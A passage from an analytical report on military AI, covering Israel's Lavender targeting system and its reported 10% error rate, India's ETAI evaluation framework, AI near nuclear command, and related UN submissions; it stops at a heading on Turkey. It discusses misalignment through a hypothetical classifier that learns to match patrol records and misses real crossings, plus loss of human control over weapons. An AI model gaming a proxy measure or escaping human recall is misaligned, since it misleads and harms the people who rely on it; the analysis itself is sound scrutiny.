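|---|---|---|
| Status of Lavender's output | Officers treated it much like an order | A database that organises existing intelligence, and not a list of people eligible for attack |
| Review by an analyst | About 20 seconds for a junior suspect | An independent examination of every target, which an authorised intelligence officer must then approve |
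| Expected civilian deaths | A fixed limit of 15 or 20 for each junior militant | A separate assessment for every strike |
| Error rate | About 10% | None given, but the tools "reduce the risk of errors" |

The officers spoke anonymously but from first-hand experience, and some described their own part in strikes they had come to regret. Four of the six officers gave the figure of 37,000 people marked, but the account of the 20-second review comes from only one, a senior officer whom Abraham calls B. Coverage in *The Guardian* adds little independent support because +972 had shared the accounts with that newspaper, as Fortune (2024) noted. SpaceWar attributes its quotation about 20 seconds to officers who spoke to *The Guardian*, but it matches B.'s statement word for word.

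The officers also contradict one another about timing. In Abraham's reconstruction, the army approved the automatic use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war. An officer called E. said that the mass bombing of junior militants took place only in the first week or two. Another source recalled that the tracking programs did not include everyone Lavender had marked until some weeks later. If E. is right, the army may have stopped most of these strikes at about the time it approved using the lists automatically.

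The army's explainer is good evidence of its rules but weak evidence of what officers did in October 2023. It describes a standing procedure of the Intelligence Directorate under which no one may designate a target on the strength of Habsora or Lavender alone. The army gives no figures for how long reviews took or how many suggestions analysts rejected. Its public line has also changed. In November 2023, its spokesperson promoted Habsora as a way "to produce targets at a fast pace". In the later explainer, the army denies that the tools can "select or generate targets on their own". The two statements are compatible if the denial covers only targeting without human involvement.

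Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), which compares the accounts, observes that the army does not seem to deny using technology to produce targets on a large scale. It also cites two Israeli academics, Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, who regard the tools as only "a very preliminary" part of targeting. Much of the disagreement could therefore arise because one account describes a written procedure and the other a wartime shortcut. But the accounts contradict each other on whether an analyst examined the intelligence on each person, and on whether officers weighed civilian deaths strike by strike or applied a fixed number.

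The army stresses that several people review each suggested target before it is bombed. The protection this gives depends on whether they check independently. Suppose a list of 1,000 names contains 100 wrong ones, and the analyst, the intelligence officer and the commander each catch half of the errors that reach them. About 12 wrong names get through. If the officer and the commander simply trust the analyst's file, 50 get through, even though all three people approved each one.

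Proper checks would have taken a lot of time, but they were possible. At 20 seconds each, 37,000 reviews take about 206 hours, or five working weeks for one person. At an hour each, they would occupy 100 analysts for 37 ten-hour days. One officer who defended the practice told Abraham that junior militants were not worth that effort, and that he was willing to accept the machine's margin of error. Because he expected mistakes, this is not quite automation bias.

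### Ten per cent of 37,000

According to Abraham's sources, intelligence staff measured the error rate about two weeks into the war. They manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. Since the sample contained only marked people, the remaining 10% is the share of wrong names on the list. This differs from the 5% in the earlier drone example, which was the share of all harmless objects that the classifier flagged.

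Ten per cent of 37,000 is 3,700 people, but sampling error alone makes that figure approximate. If the staff checked 400 names, the true number could plausibly be between about 2,600 and 4,800. If Lavender scored all 2.3 million residents and wrongly marked 3,700, a salesman could describe the same performance as correctly classifying about 99.8% of non-militants.

The multiplication is also valid only if the error rate stayed the same as the list grew, which is unlikely. B. recalled that on days without enough targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold", and that 37,000 was the number at its peak. People with lower scores resemble known militants less, so the names added by lowering the threshold will normally include a larger share of mistakes. As a hypothetical example, if the staff tested a list of 27,000 names with 10% errors and officers later added 10,000 names with 30% errors, the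 full list would contain 5,700 wrong names, or about 15%. There is no report of a second test at the lower threshold.

It is also unclear what the checkers counted as correct. Abraham describes the sample as a test of "affiliation with Hamas", but elsewhere describes the errors as people outside its military wing. These standards differ because Hamas also ran Gaza's police, ministries and civil defence. A source who had worked with the data scientists said that the scientists included civil defence workers in the training data as operatives. If the checkers used the same loose definition, they would have counted a civil defence worker marked by the system as a correct identification. Under the army's procedure, people are lawful targets only if they belong to an organised armed group or participate directly in hostilities, so the share of marked people who were not lawful targets could have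 been well above 10%.

A rough comparison supports this. In 2023, +972 reported that Israel estimated Hamas had about 30,000 members in Gaza. If 90% of Lavender's 37,000 names were right, the list contained 33,300 militants. Members of Islamic Jihad may account for the difference, but so could a definition of "militant" that included people who weren't fighters.

Even when Lavender correctly identified a militant, the army could bomb the wrong person. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger, whom the army then bombed at home. The officers also described strikes on houses that the intended target had already left. The account of the sample does not suggest that it covered these later errors, so the share of strikes that missed their intended target may have been higher than the share of wrong names.

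Defenders of such systems reasonably ask whether human analysts would do better. B. had more trust in a statistical method "than a soldier who lost a friend two days ago". But neither the army nor its critics have published an error rate for human analysts. The sample check does not provide one, because it treated the human reviewers' judgments as correct, so its 10% figure does not separate any mistakes of theirs from the system's.

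A fair test would give the analysts and the software the same cases. Before the war, analysts mostly investigated a few dozen senior commanders, on whom the army had extensive files. Lavender had to find junior members, whom Israel had not routinely tracked, according to B. So a low human error rate on commanders would not show that analysts could have identified junior members more accurately than Lavender did.

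The number of mistakes depends on volume as well as accuracy. If analysts producing Kochavi's 50 targets a year were wrong 20% of the time, they would make ten mistakes a year. A system that produced 100 targets a day and was wrong 10% of the time would make ten mistakes a day.

The error rate is also a poor guide to how many civilians died. One officer, A., gave the example of a militant at home with ten civilians. If the army bombs ten such houses and kills everyone inside, 110 people die. Of these, 100 are civilians if every target was correctly identified, and 101 if one in ten was not. In this example, the decision to attack people at home accounts for nearly all the civilian deaths, and a better classifier would save almost nobody unless it led to fewer strikes.

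David Omand, a former head of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, argued that if things were going wrong, it was because of "the wrong rules, not because the machines are malfunctioning" (The National, 2024). He also warned against quick conclusions, because Israel had given no outsider independent access to the system. The officers' testimony supports him on the rules, but it also describes faults in the software and its data, such as those involving the phones. Outsiders have also seen no sign of a process for correcting the model during operations, according to *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI.

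### Reporting since 2024

Later coverage has added more witnesses and arguments, but no new measurement of Lavender's accuracy. The Jerusalem Post reported that the army told *The Washington Post* its tools had "minimized collateral damage and raised the accuracy of the human-led process". The army gave no figures for either claim. Andersin's article concludes that Lavender may have misidentified thousands of civilians, but it repeats the 10% figure from Abraham and does not confirm it independently.

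Andersin identifies facial recognition as a possible source of error, which the 2024 account barely covers. Israel has used facial recognition at checkpoints in Gaza, and whistleblowers have described wrongful arrests after the software misidentified civilians as wanted militants. Poor light, movement and bad camera angles make false matches more likely. If Lavender uses such matches as data, which is unproven, a false match at a checkpoint could raise a person's score without any later reviewer knowing why.

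Another investigation used a database kept by the Military Intelligence Directorate to examine civilian deaths. According to Common Dreams, the army confirmed that the database existed but disputed the figures. The army therefore has internal records that someone could use to check its claims about accuracy.

The largest addition is *NAZA*, a documentary named after the army's Hebrew acronym for collateral damage, which premiered in Venice in September 2026. The film draws on earlier reporting and testimony from 24 anonymous military and intelligence personnel, according to Tech Times UK's *New Venice Documentary 'NAZA' Exposes Israel's Targeting Systems in Gaza* (2026). Its directors, Abraham and Szor (2026), in *‘NAZA’*, present it as evidence that the killing of civilians was calculated and intentional. This is a different charge from unreliability, because an accurate system would serve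 an army that kills civilians on purpose better than a faulty one.

Twenty-four witnesses are more persuasive than six, but Abraham is behind both the article and the film, and some of the witnesses may be the same people. *NAZA review* (Mottram, 2026) reports that the military issued a ten-page response and that Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu called the film "a false, misleading, and biased narrative". A hostile opinion piece, *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel* (Zlochin, 2026), questions whether the witnesses had first-hand knowledge of the decisions they describe. This is a sensible test to apply to each claim, because an officer who approved names knows how long an approval took but may know the error rate only because a superior announced it.

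The army updated its explainer about five weeks after the premiere. The revised text includes questions and answers on who approves attacks but still doesn't give an error rate.

Ben Daniel (2026) is more concerned with scale than with machine error in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, an opinion essay in +972. The essay argues that because lawyers assess attacks one at a time, thousands of separately approved strikes can add up to mass killing without anyone judging the total. In this view, AI supplied targets for a government that wanted more destruction than the old procedures could justify. The essay cites an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting two days into the war, at which the chief of staff reported 1,500 targets struck and Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000.

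The army's figures support only part of this argument. It struck 2,687 targets in the first five days, or about 540 a day, and 15,000 in the first 35 days, or about 410 a day after the first five. The fastest bombing came before the reported approval of Lavender's lists. Half of the early targets were what the army calls "power targets", such as high-rises and public buildings, and former officers told +972 that the army hit these to put pressure on civilians. Political orders and looser rules explain the opening days better than Lavender does.

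AI is a better explanation for how long the bombing lasted. In 2014 and 2021, the air force ran out of worthwhile targets within weeks at 100 to 200 strikes a day. In 2023, it kept up more than twice that pace for over a month. Habsora and Lavender probably helped, although the decision to treat every junior militant's home as a target would have lengthened the target list even without them.

### Israeli writing on the "target machine"

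An Israeli officer had argued for this kind of system before the war in *The Human-Machine Team*, published in English in 2021 under the pen name Brigadier General Y.S. The book proposed a "target machine" that could produce tens of thousands of targets in wartime. Five sources told Abraham that Y.S. commanded Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit. In the passages Abraham quotes, Y.S. describes the problem as a "human bottleneck" in both finding and approving targets. Y.S. wants as much data as possible and expects the machine to discover new warning signs by itself, but leaves the decision to attack to humans.

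If a person must approve every target, using a machine to speed up only the search makes the queue for approval longer. The army can then hire more reviewers, attack fewer targets or spend less time reviewing each one. In their testimony, the officers described spending less time on each target.

The book's examples of suspicious behaviour also show how such a system might become less reliable during a war. They include changing phones every few months and moving house often, which might distinguish militants in peacetime. But one of Abraham's sources pointed out that in war "Palestinians change phones all the time", and by late November 2023 the fighting had displaced about 1.7 million people. If Lavender used similar signs, displaced civilians would have looked more like militants as the war went on, and an accuracy check from the second week would not have caught this.

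A colonel identified only as Yoav, who led Unit 8200's data science and AI centre, described a working system of this type in a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University. He said it had helped find Hamas missile commanders in 2021, and that his unit ranked the results and set a threshold. He stressed that "people of flesh and blood take the decisions". He did not name Lavender, but his lecture fits Abraham's description of a scoring system better than the army's description of a general-purpose database.

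The passages Abraham quotes from the book and the lecture are mostly about speed and volume, with a human decision as the safeguard. None is about misidentification, over-trust or loss of control. But Abraham, a journalist, was tracing the origins of mass target production, so the quotations are a poor sample of everything the two officers said.

Officers are more likely to argue about failure in Hebrew publications. The main ones are *Maarachot*, the army's long-established journal, and *Bein HaKtavim*, a journal on operational thought. Liran Antebi and others write about military AI at the Institute for National Security Studies, a think tank in Tel Aviv. The English-language dispute over Lavender relies on one book and one lecture, and is not evidence of what these writers discuss or leave out.

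*The Very Long Game* (Borchert, Schütz and Verbovszky, 2024), a collection of 25 national studies, includes a chapter on Israel. Every chapter follows the same plan, which covers how armed forces view AI, develop it, organise and pay for it, put it into service and train people to use it. The plan has no separate heading for failure, although an author could still raise over-trust under training. If a chapter treats risk only briefly, that does not prove that the country's officers ignore it.

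The officers' testimony is the best evidence of a concern about human over-reliance. A member of the army's targeting centre told +972 in 2023 that "we are judged according to how many targets we manage to generate". As with the surveillance program described earlier, the measure of performance was badly chosen, but here it was used to judge people, so the problem did not require a misaligned machine. Another officer told Abraham that he had added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen, and that he later thought someone more senior should have made the decision. Control over who went on the list had moved far down the hierarchy, although senior commanders could still have stopped the bombing, so this was not loss of control in the usual sense.

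### The UN submission and the new AI bodies

Israel's reply to the UN's 2025 survey contains none of this detail. Israel calls for a "pragmatic, balanced and incremental approach" and argues that states should not stigmatise military AI, because it may help armed forces comply with international humanitarian law. Its practical measures are legal reviews, a responsible chain of human command, care by the personnel involved, and oversight by senior officials where the consequences could be grave. Israel mentions "potential risks" once, without naming any.

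Israel's response does not mention technical failure, hacking, automation bias, misalignment or loss of control. This omission is more significant than most because the UN had asked about challenges as well as opportunities, and misidentification was by then the best-known criticism of Israel's use of AI. It probably reflects caution more than ignorance, since Israel was facing accusations over its targeting and had little reason to list the ways targeting software goes wrong.

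Much of Israel's list follows the wording of the Political Declaration, which Israel has endorsed. Under the declaration, states should also train personnel against automation bias, test systems rigorously, and be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways, but Israel left these measures out of its summary of "commonly shared principles". Russia, which rejects reliability as a term for international debate, told the UN more about testing and deactivation than Israel did.

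The AI and Autonomy Administration, which the Defence Ministry opened at the end of 2024 within its research and development directorate, is partly responsible for future systems. It is the ministry's first new administration in more than two decades and serves all branches of the armed forces. According to the Israel Ministry of Defense's *Israel MOD Establishes AI and Autonomy Administration* (2025), its purposes include operational superiority, fewer casualties, a faster tempo and better use of resources. The announcement contains nothing on testing, reliability or ethics, which is normal for a press release about an opening ceremony. However, neither it nor the army's explainer gives an accuracy threshold that a system must meet before use.

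The explainer comes closest to a published rule. It requires a trained analyst to identify each target and an authorised officer to approve it "regardless of how accurate" the tools are. This guards against treating a good test result as permission to skip the review, which Abraham's sources say happened after the sample check. The rule covers the analyst and the officer but leaves open how often the army tests the software, who may change the threshold, and what happens after a mistaken strike.

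Such a rule will be harder to apply to machines that act alone. The army can give an analyst an hour to examine a name on a list, but a robot may have to identify a fighter when no analyst is available. In 2026 Eyal Zamir, who set up the Administration when he was the ministry's director general and later became chief of staff, announced a new branch of the armed forces for unmanned systems and AI. It was due to open by early December, according to CTech's *IDF to create new branch for AI and autonomous warfare*. Zamir expects its machines to fight beside crewed units "or in independent missions".

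At a defence technology conference in Tel Aviv, Zamir warned that AI lets Israel's enemies catch up, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Eyal Zamir warns how AI 'allows enemies to narrow tech gaps'*.

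## India: a published framework for trustworthy military AI

India has a framework for deciding whether a military AI system deserves trust. On 17 October 2024, General Anil Chauhan, then Chief of Defence Staff, and Samir V. Kamat, who chaired the Defence Research and Development Organisation (DRDO), launched the Evaluating Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ETAI) Framework and Guidelines for the Armed Forces. The Indian government has described what ETAI contains, whereas Russia has told the UN little more than the title of its 2022 Concept. Two web searches found official summaries and news reports, but not the full text.

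### From principles to measures

The Scientific Analysis Group, a DRDO laboratory that works mainly on codes and ciphers, developed ETAI. The fullest public description comes from a government press release, which IndiaAI, the government's AI portal, has summarised in English. According to that summary, ETAI has three levels:

- Five principles: reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency, fairness, and privacy.
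- Criteria for evaluating whether a system is trustworthy.
- Measures, set out in the guidelines, that developers can take in the "AI pipeline" to meet the criteria. The pipeline is the sequence of steps from collecting data to training, testing and using a model.

The summary names all five principles but none of the criteria or measures. As a hypothetical example, a criterion under the principle of robustness could be that a camera's detection rate in fog must stay within five percentage points of its rate in clear weather. The matching measure would be to collect images in fog and keep some of them back for testing. An outsider would need the criteria to judge how strict ETAI is, because a principle as broad as "robustness" sets no limit that a system could fail to meet.

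Suma Varughese, a DRDO director general, described ETAI as a "risk-based assessment framework". The phrase usually means that testers are stricter with systems whose failure would do more harm. For example, software that picks targets would face stricter tests than software that orders spare parts. It is unclear who decides how risky a system is.

At the launch, Chauhan said that AI systems must work as intended and withstand adversaries' attacks. Kamat called reliability and robustness essential to preventing "mission failures and unintended consequences". Technical failure and hostile interference were thus both reasons for writing ETAI. The summary does not mention automation bias, misalignment or loss of control.

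There is no public sign that ETAI is binding. The Week's *Defence ops to get smarter* quotes the defence ministry as saying the framework and guidelines "offer" developers and evaluators a structured approach. Neither the portal nor the magazine mentions a requirement to use ETAI, a deadline, or a penalty for ignoring it.

The government has also not publicly named any system assessed under ETAI. India's conflict with Pakistan in May 2025, seven months after the launch, was an early occasion to do so. Sareen's *Algorithmic Sovereignty in South Asia* describes India's use of AI in that conflict, from autonomous drones to predictive logistics. Developers had probably finished many of these systems before ETAI existed, and the armed forces could have assessed others in secret.

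India has given conflicting accounts of whether ETAI is finished. In its *UNSG Submission*, a reply to the UN survey of 2025, the government wrote that it "is developing" a framework, although Chauhan had launched one with the same name and five principles months before. In October 2026, Kamaljeet Sehrawat, a member of parliament speaking for India in the General Assembly's disarmament committee, said that India "has developed" one. IANS's *India developing safeguards for AI use in defence through framework for evaluation* (2026), which quotes Sehrawat, still used the present tense in its headline. The diplomats may have worked from an old draft in 2025, or DRDO may have considered the launch version open to revision. Sehrawat did not say what had changed since the launch.

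### A border camera put through the framework

Suppose the army wants software that monitors thermal cameras along a mountain border and raises an alarm when it detects a person. The criteria are not public, so the tests below are guesses at what a competent evaluator would try under each principle.

| Principle | Possible test | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability and robustness | Measure detection by day, at night, in fog and in snow, on footage the developers have never seen | People are so rare among the moving shapes that most alarms are false |
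| Safety and security | Plant mislabelled images in the training data, or cross under a heat-shielding blanket | An opponent uses a trick that no tester has thought of |
| Transparency | Check that the software marks the part of the image that set off the alarm | A soldier accepts a clear explanation of a wrong answer |
| Fairness | Compare false alarms for herders from different communities | The error rate is equal for everyone and too high |
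| Privacy | Check how long the system stores images of villagers | Deleting images on time does not make the alarms any more accurate |

These tests would catch many problems. A classifier trained only on summer footage would fail when tested in snow, and a developer who had bought images from an unknown supplier would have to explain where they came from.

They would be less useful for predicting how soldiers respond to the alarms, most of which will be false, as with the drone camera described earlier. After a month of alarms set off by goats, dogs and blowing branches, a tired sentry may start ignoring them. This is the opposite of automation bias, but it would help an infiltrator just as much. Evaluators would notice the problem only if they tested the software and the sentry together over many nights.

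Misalignment is harder to catch. Suppose the army retrains the classifier on patrol reports, in which an alarm counts as real only if soldiers find someone. In one month, 50 people cross near the post and 50 cross in a distant valley. Patrols arrive in time to find 45 people near the post but only 10 in the valley. They record the 45 crossings they miss as false alarms. From these records, the classifier learns that shapes in the valley are usually not worth reporting.

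| | Perfect detector | Classifier that ignores the valley |
|---|---|---|
| Crossings detected, out of 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Crossings on which it agrees with the patrol records | 55 | 85 |

The worse detector scores higher because it has learned to predict what patrols will confirm, whereas the army wanted to know who was crossing. An evaluator who treated the patrol records as the truth would approve it as reliable, but one who sent soldiers through the valley on known dates would quickly discover the problem. An evaluation under ETAI could therefore catch this kind of misalignment if the criteria require test data independent of the training records, but a requirement for "reliability" alone does not guarantee that.

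A camera that only raises alarms poses little risk of loss of control, because the army can switch it off and send more sentries. The risk grows if the army connects the camera to a remotely operated gun or an armed drone. An evaluator would then need to check whether a person can stop the weapon after it has picked a target, and what the weapon does when its data link fails. None of the five principles explicitly mentions human control. A criterion under "safety" may cover it, but going by the public description alone, a weapon could be accurate, secure, transparent, fair and private even if no one could recall it.

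### What India told the UN

In its submission to the UN, India calls human judgement and oversight "essential to mitigate risks" and to comply with international humanitarian law. It describes ETAI separately, three paragraphs later.

India also wants any regulation to cover the applications and use of military AI, "and not the technology and its constituent components". It asks other states not to stigmatise the technology or restrict access to it for development. One practical argument for this position is that the same image-recognition model can count cattle or find infiltrators, so a rule against the model would hurt farmers as well as the army. India also has reason to be wary of technology controls, because foreign governments restricted sales to it after its nuclear tests in 1974 and 1998.

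The weakness of the argument is that some faults, such as poisoned training data or a bad scoring rule, exist before anyone uses the system. A regulator who looks only at use would discover them late. India's own framework, ETAI, includes measures for how developers build a system. The submission is also not entirely consistent. One paragraph supports efforts to regulate "the development, deployment and use" of military AI, but the next confines regulation to applications and use. The two are compatible only if India would accept rules about how developers work but not about which chips and models they may have.

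India mentions risks only briefly, as "ethical, legal and security challenges", and does not describe how a system might fail. Like Israel and Russia, it says AI may also improve compliance with humanitarian law. But it offers its five principles as "a foundation for further discussions" on regulation. Two of them, reliability and transparency, are close to terms that Russia wants to keep out of the international debate. India is therefore more willing than Russia to discuss reliability internationally, although it also wants any rules to respect "national jurisdiction and competence".

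### Officers and research institutes

Indian officers, many of them retired, publish through research institutes in New Delhi. Their papers are in English and express personal views, not doctrine, but discuss failure in far more detail than the government does.

The most thorough published framework is a paper by Pawan Anand, a retired major general, and Ashish Nagaich, a colonel, for the United Service Institution of India (USI), an old military society. Anand and Nagaich (2026) argue that there is a basic mismatch between AI, which is probabilistic and gives answers that are likely to be right, and military operations, which aim at "definite and assured victory". They may overstate how new this problem is, since artillery and intelligence estimates have always been probabilistic, but commanders can learn from experience how far shells scatter, and AI errors may be harder to predict.

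All five kinds of trouble appear in their paper in some form:

| Kind of trouble | How Anand and Nagaich describe it |
|---|---|
| Technical failure | "Algorithmic brittleness", in which a system fails when conditions differ slightly from its training data |
| Hostile interference | Hacking, data poisoning, spoofing and manipulation of sensors |
| Automation bias | Operators who "blindly trust the AI system", and others who trust it too little and keep overriding it |
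| Misalignment | "Alignment and identification errors" in Israel's Lavender system |
| Loss of control | Unintended outcomes "that may be impossible to correct in time" |

They also explain why testing before a war has limited value. Secrecy keeps training data from developers, and nobody can test a system against tricks the enemy has not yet used. An arms race could tempt states to shorten their tests further. They warn that a government might start a conflict more readily if it could blame the consequences on "deviations" by its AI.

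The paper's use of "alignment" is unusual in a military text, but its meaning is uncertain. Elsewhere the paper calls for AI to be aligned with society's ethical and legal standards, which is broader than whether a system pursues the goal its developers intended. It does not explain which of Lavender's errors were errors of alignment. One candidate is the reported inclusion of civil defence workers in the training data as militants. A system that then flagged more civil defence workers would have been correctly applying what it learned from that data. The paper is good evidence that Indian officers have encountered the term, but weaker evidence that they distinguish a misaligned system from an inaccurate one.

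Much of the other writing is about speed. In a January brief for CENJOWS, a joint-services research centre, Lieutenant General A. B. Shivane (2026) wrote that AI should provide an advantage and "not take over operational control", because autonomy without oversight had already led to attacks on friendly troops and civilian assets. In an August paper for the army's Centre for Land Warfare Studies (CLAWS), Shivane (2026) wrote that AI and other technologies are shortening the time between detecting a target and destroying it, and predicted "a decisive edge" for the army that masters this. Both positions are reasonable, but faster strikes leave less time for oversight. If software finds a target in ten seconds and the commander wants it destroyed within a minute, the person responsible for oversight has at most 50 seconds.

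Meghna Pradhan (2026) wrote about the war in Iran in a March commentary for the Manohar Parrikar Institute for Defence Studies and Analyses (MP-IDSA), which the defence ministry funds. Pradhan observed that a "hyper-condensed" decision cycle leaves the human operator little time to cross-verify. Training soldiers against automation bias would not help much, since even a sceptical operator needs time to check a second source.

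In *Artificial Intelligence in Warfare*, an article for the air force's Centre for Aerospace Power and Strategic Studies (CAPSS), retired air vice marshal Mohan traces the appeal of speed to John Boyd, an American fighter pilot. Boyd described combat as a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. He emphasized adapting one's decisions to the situation, which an army fails to do when it acts faster on a wrong identification.

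CAPSS has also published a plan for gradually removing people from the loop. In *Indian Defence Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Gowri (2025) expects armed forces to start with systems whose outputs humans check, move to systems that humans only supervise, and "ultimately" reach full automation with minimal intervention, once they have enough confidence in performance and safety. Gowri takes this sequence from a trade article about automated data governance in business. A firm can correct mistakes in automated file labelling the next day, which is seldom possible after a strike. In the conclusion, Gowri is more cautious and recommends keeping humans in the loop at first, then combining human supervision with rigorous, repeated assessment to catch faults that appear after deployment. The second step would help with the border camera, whose fault arises only when the army retrains it.

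Reliability also appears in shorter pieces, though often as a single item in a list. *Human-Machine Teaming*, a news-site article by Maan, a CLAWS associate fellow, names "robust algorithmic reliability" as critical to military effectiveness, alongside cybersecurity and ethics. The army's AI handbook for senior commanders covers data bias and algorithmic brittleness and explains how AI differs from simple automation, according to Organiser's *Digitalisation 3.0 and the rise of an AI-ready Indian Army* (2025). Organiser, a Hindu nationalist weekly, presents the handbook as an expression of Indian civilisation, so its article is weak evidence of the handbook's quality, but the weekly had no obvious reason to invent a passage on brittleness.

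### AI near nuclear command

India has nuclear weapons and two nuclear-armed neighbours, China and Pakistan. In April 2026 the Observer Research Foundation, a large Indian think tank, published *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3*, a commentary by Sameer Patil and Rahul Rawat on the risks of AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems through which leaders receive warnings and give orders to launch. It discusses a UN General Assembly resolution of December 2025 that calls on states to declare that such systems will stay under human control and will not be able to start a nuclear attack by themselves. The resolution passed by 118 votes to nine, with 44 abstentions. Russia and Israel voted against it, but India did not.

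Patil and Rawat see "little indication" that India will automate its nuclear command in the short to medium term. They say this is because political leaders keep tight control over the weapons and India's defence AI industry is still young. India's declared policy of not using nuclear weapons first also gives it less reason to hurry, because a state that plans only to retaliate has less need to decide within minutes.

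Yet they also argue that India "cannot afford doctrinal rigidity" while other nuclear powers adopt AI, and that it should upgrade its command systems to survive an attack. This advice is compatible with human control. A more resilient radio network does not have to use AI, and AI that filters radar signals leaves the decision to a person, although the filter can shape that decision before the person makes it.

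More accurate processing could reduce false alarms, but shorter decision times could increase misperception. Even with accurate software, most alarms could be false, because real attacks are even rarer than targets in a city. If a surprise attack occurs once a century and the software raises a false alarm once a decade, about ten of every 11 alarms will be false. A leader who knew this would wait for other evidence, but one who knew only that the software had correctly identified every test missile might not wait.

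Anand and Nagaich are more worried than Patil and Rawat. They write that linking AI to weapons of mass destruction would make any failure much worse, and that fast systems could create "first-strike instability", in which each side is tempted to attack before the other's machines can react. Conventional accidents between India and Pakistan are already dangerous. In 2022, India mistakenly fired a BrahMos cruise missile into Pakistan.

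Patil and Rawat cite "the absence of any concrete plans" for AI in India's nuclear forces as evidence that the country's approach is responsible. This is weak evidence, because governments are especially unlikely to publish their plans for nuclear command. The constraints they describe, political control and a young industry, support their forecast better.

### The doctrine and the Sarvam agreement of October 2026

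Defence Minister Rajnath Singh released a new Land Warfare Doctrine on 23 October 2026, the army's first since 2018. A search for its text found only press coverage. Two days before the release, Rana (2026), in *Army set to adopt new Land Warfare Doctrine*, reported that AI and unmanned platforms "are expected to play a growing role in surveillance, targeting and decision-making". The quoted words are the newspaper's own forecast. At the release, Singh urged the army to speed up its work on AI and autonomous systems, according to Daily Pioneer's *Rajnath unveils land warfare doctrine at Army conference* (2026), which does not quote the doctrine on AI.

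Neither article mentions reliability, testing or human control, but news coverage of a doctrine's launch is weak evidence of what the doctrine leaves out. The 2018 doctrine called for integrating AI and robotics into warfighting, according to FORCE, an Indian defence magazine. If the new doctrine also sets out when a commander may rely on AI, it would be the most authoritative Indian text on the subject.

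Headquarters Integrated Defence Staff, the joint body that coordinates the three services, has its own policy, which Bose reviews in *Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain* as a framework for adopting AI across the armed forces. *Killer robots, drone swarms, cyberwarfare* (Pubby, 2026), in *The Economic Times*, reported that the headquarters' new tri-service policy "formally embraces" lethal autonomous weapons while keeping "meaningful human oversight". People can oversee such a weapon only before launch or by having a way to stop it, so "meaningful human oversight" needs a definition before anyone can test a weapon against it.

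Four days after the doctrine's release, the Indian AI company Sarvam announced an agreement with the same headquarters. The agreement runs for five years, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Sarvam Inks 5-Year Pact With Defence Ministry For AI Projects* (2026). Sarvam will design, develop and deploy AI for operations, training and decision support in the army, navy and air force. By the company's account, relayed in IANS's *Defence Ministry arm, Sarvam sign pact for tri-service AI projects* (2026), the ministry's priorities for military AI include target acquisition and combining data "across the sensor-to-shooter loop".

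The announcement includes two safeguards. Humans will oversee operational decisions, and a firewalled division of Sarvam called Chanakya will do the work. The firewall helps protect secrets and block intruders, but it does not make the AI more accurate. Human oversight is also limited if it covers only the final decision, because software that acquires targets has already determined what the officer sees. The company does not mention ETAI or testing. The headquarters described its aim as "secure, sovereign and scalable" AI, according to Hindustan Times' *Armed forces sign MoU with Sarvam to boost AI capabilities* (2026).

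This is company material about a memorandum of understanding. Such memoranda usually set out intentions and leave the details to later contracts, which could require an ETAI assessment for every project. It would be odd to leave out that requirement, because the government had told the UN about the framework six days earlier.

Some features of the agreement would make an assessment harder than for the border camera. All three services will use the same foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers build applications on. One thorough evaluation could therefore benefit the army, navy and air force, but any fault it missed would affect all three. A language model also writes free text, so evaluators cannot list every possible wrong answer as they can for a classifier with three labels.

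Sarvam will also supply "agentic infrastructure", software that lets a model carry out tasks as well as answer questions. An agent with access to military networks would need tests like those that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. DRDO launched ETAI two years before this agreement, and it is unclear whether ETAI's criteria cover agents.

### Can principles work without an enforcer?

Gowri makes the strongest case that they cannot. India has a Defence AI Council and a Defence AI Project Agency to guide adoption, but its governance of defence AI "lacks explicit, enforceable regulatory mechanisms" and relies on each organisation's internal practices. Without penalties, a team can save time by skipping an assessment. Gowri adds that defence organisations build their AI systems separately, which makes it harder for them to learn from each other's failures.

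DRDO's double role strengthens the criticism. Varughese promised that it would play "a key role" in implementing ETAI, but Gowri lists several DRDO laboratories that develop military AI. An organisation that assesses its own products has a reason to read a borderline result generously. In February, India's Press Information Bureau (PIB, 2026) described general AI guidelines that recommend an AI Governance Group and an AI Safety Institute, but the guidelines are not specific to defence and put "innovation over restraint".

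At least one senior officer wants firmer rules. At the AI Impact Summit in February 2026, Lieutenant General Singhal said that India must institutionalise human control "not as a slogan, but as law", according to Rediff's *AI in Defence*. The law would define which functions AI may assist, which it may make recommendations on, and which must remain human decisions. Singhal also wanted the armed forces to treat AI-enabled systems as weapon systems and test them accordingly. That would include decision-support software, which makes sense when its output determines where a missile goes.

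One reply to the critics is that armed forces can enforce a standard without a new law or regulator by refusing to buy systems that fail it. India's Defence Acquisition Procedure, revised in April 2024, already covers projects whose main product is AI output, and a Directorate of Standardisation sets common requirements for the services. The ministry could write ETAI's criteria into both the procedure and those requirements. ETAI also goes further than the Pentagon principles that the Russian engineer Burenok dismissed as good intentions, because it provides criteria and measures. There is also a case for waiting to set legal limits, because a limit that engineers fix before they have much test data may measure the wrong thing, as the patrol records did.

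This reply is persuasive about what India could do, but evidence that India has done it is missing, perhaps because of secrecy. The ministry could provide such evidence without revealing any weakness to an enemy by publishing a tender that requires an ETAI assessment or reporting how many systems DRDO has sent back for more work.

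## Turkey and Azerbaijan: a drone exporter and its customer

Turkey makes and exports armed drones, which Azerbaijan used in its 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh. Turkey does not appear to have published a military doctrine on AI or a counterpart to India's ETAI framework. Evidence of its official position comes from a diplomatic paper, civilian AI plans and the work of its arms procurement agency. Even less evidence is available on Azerbaijan's position.

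### What Ankara has put in writing

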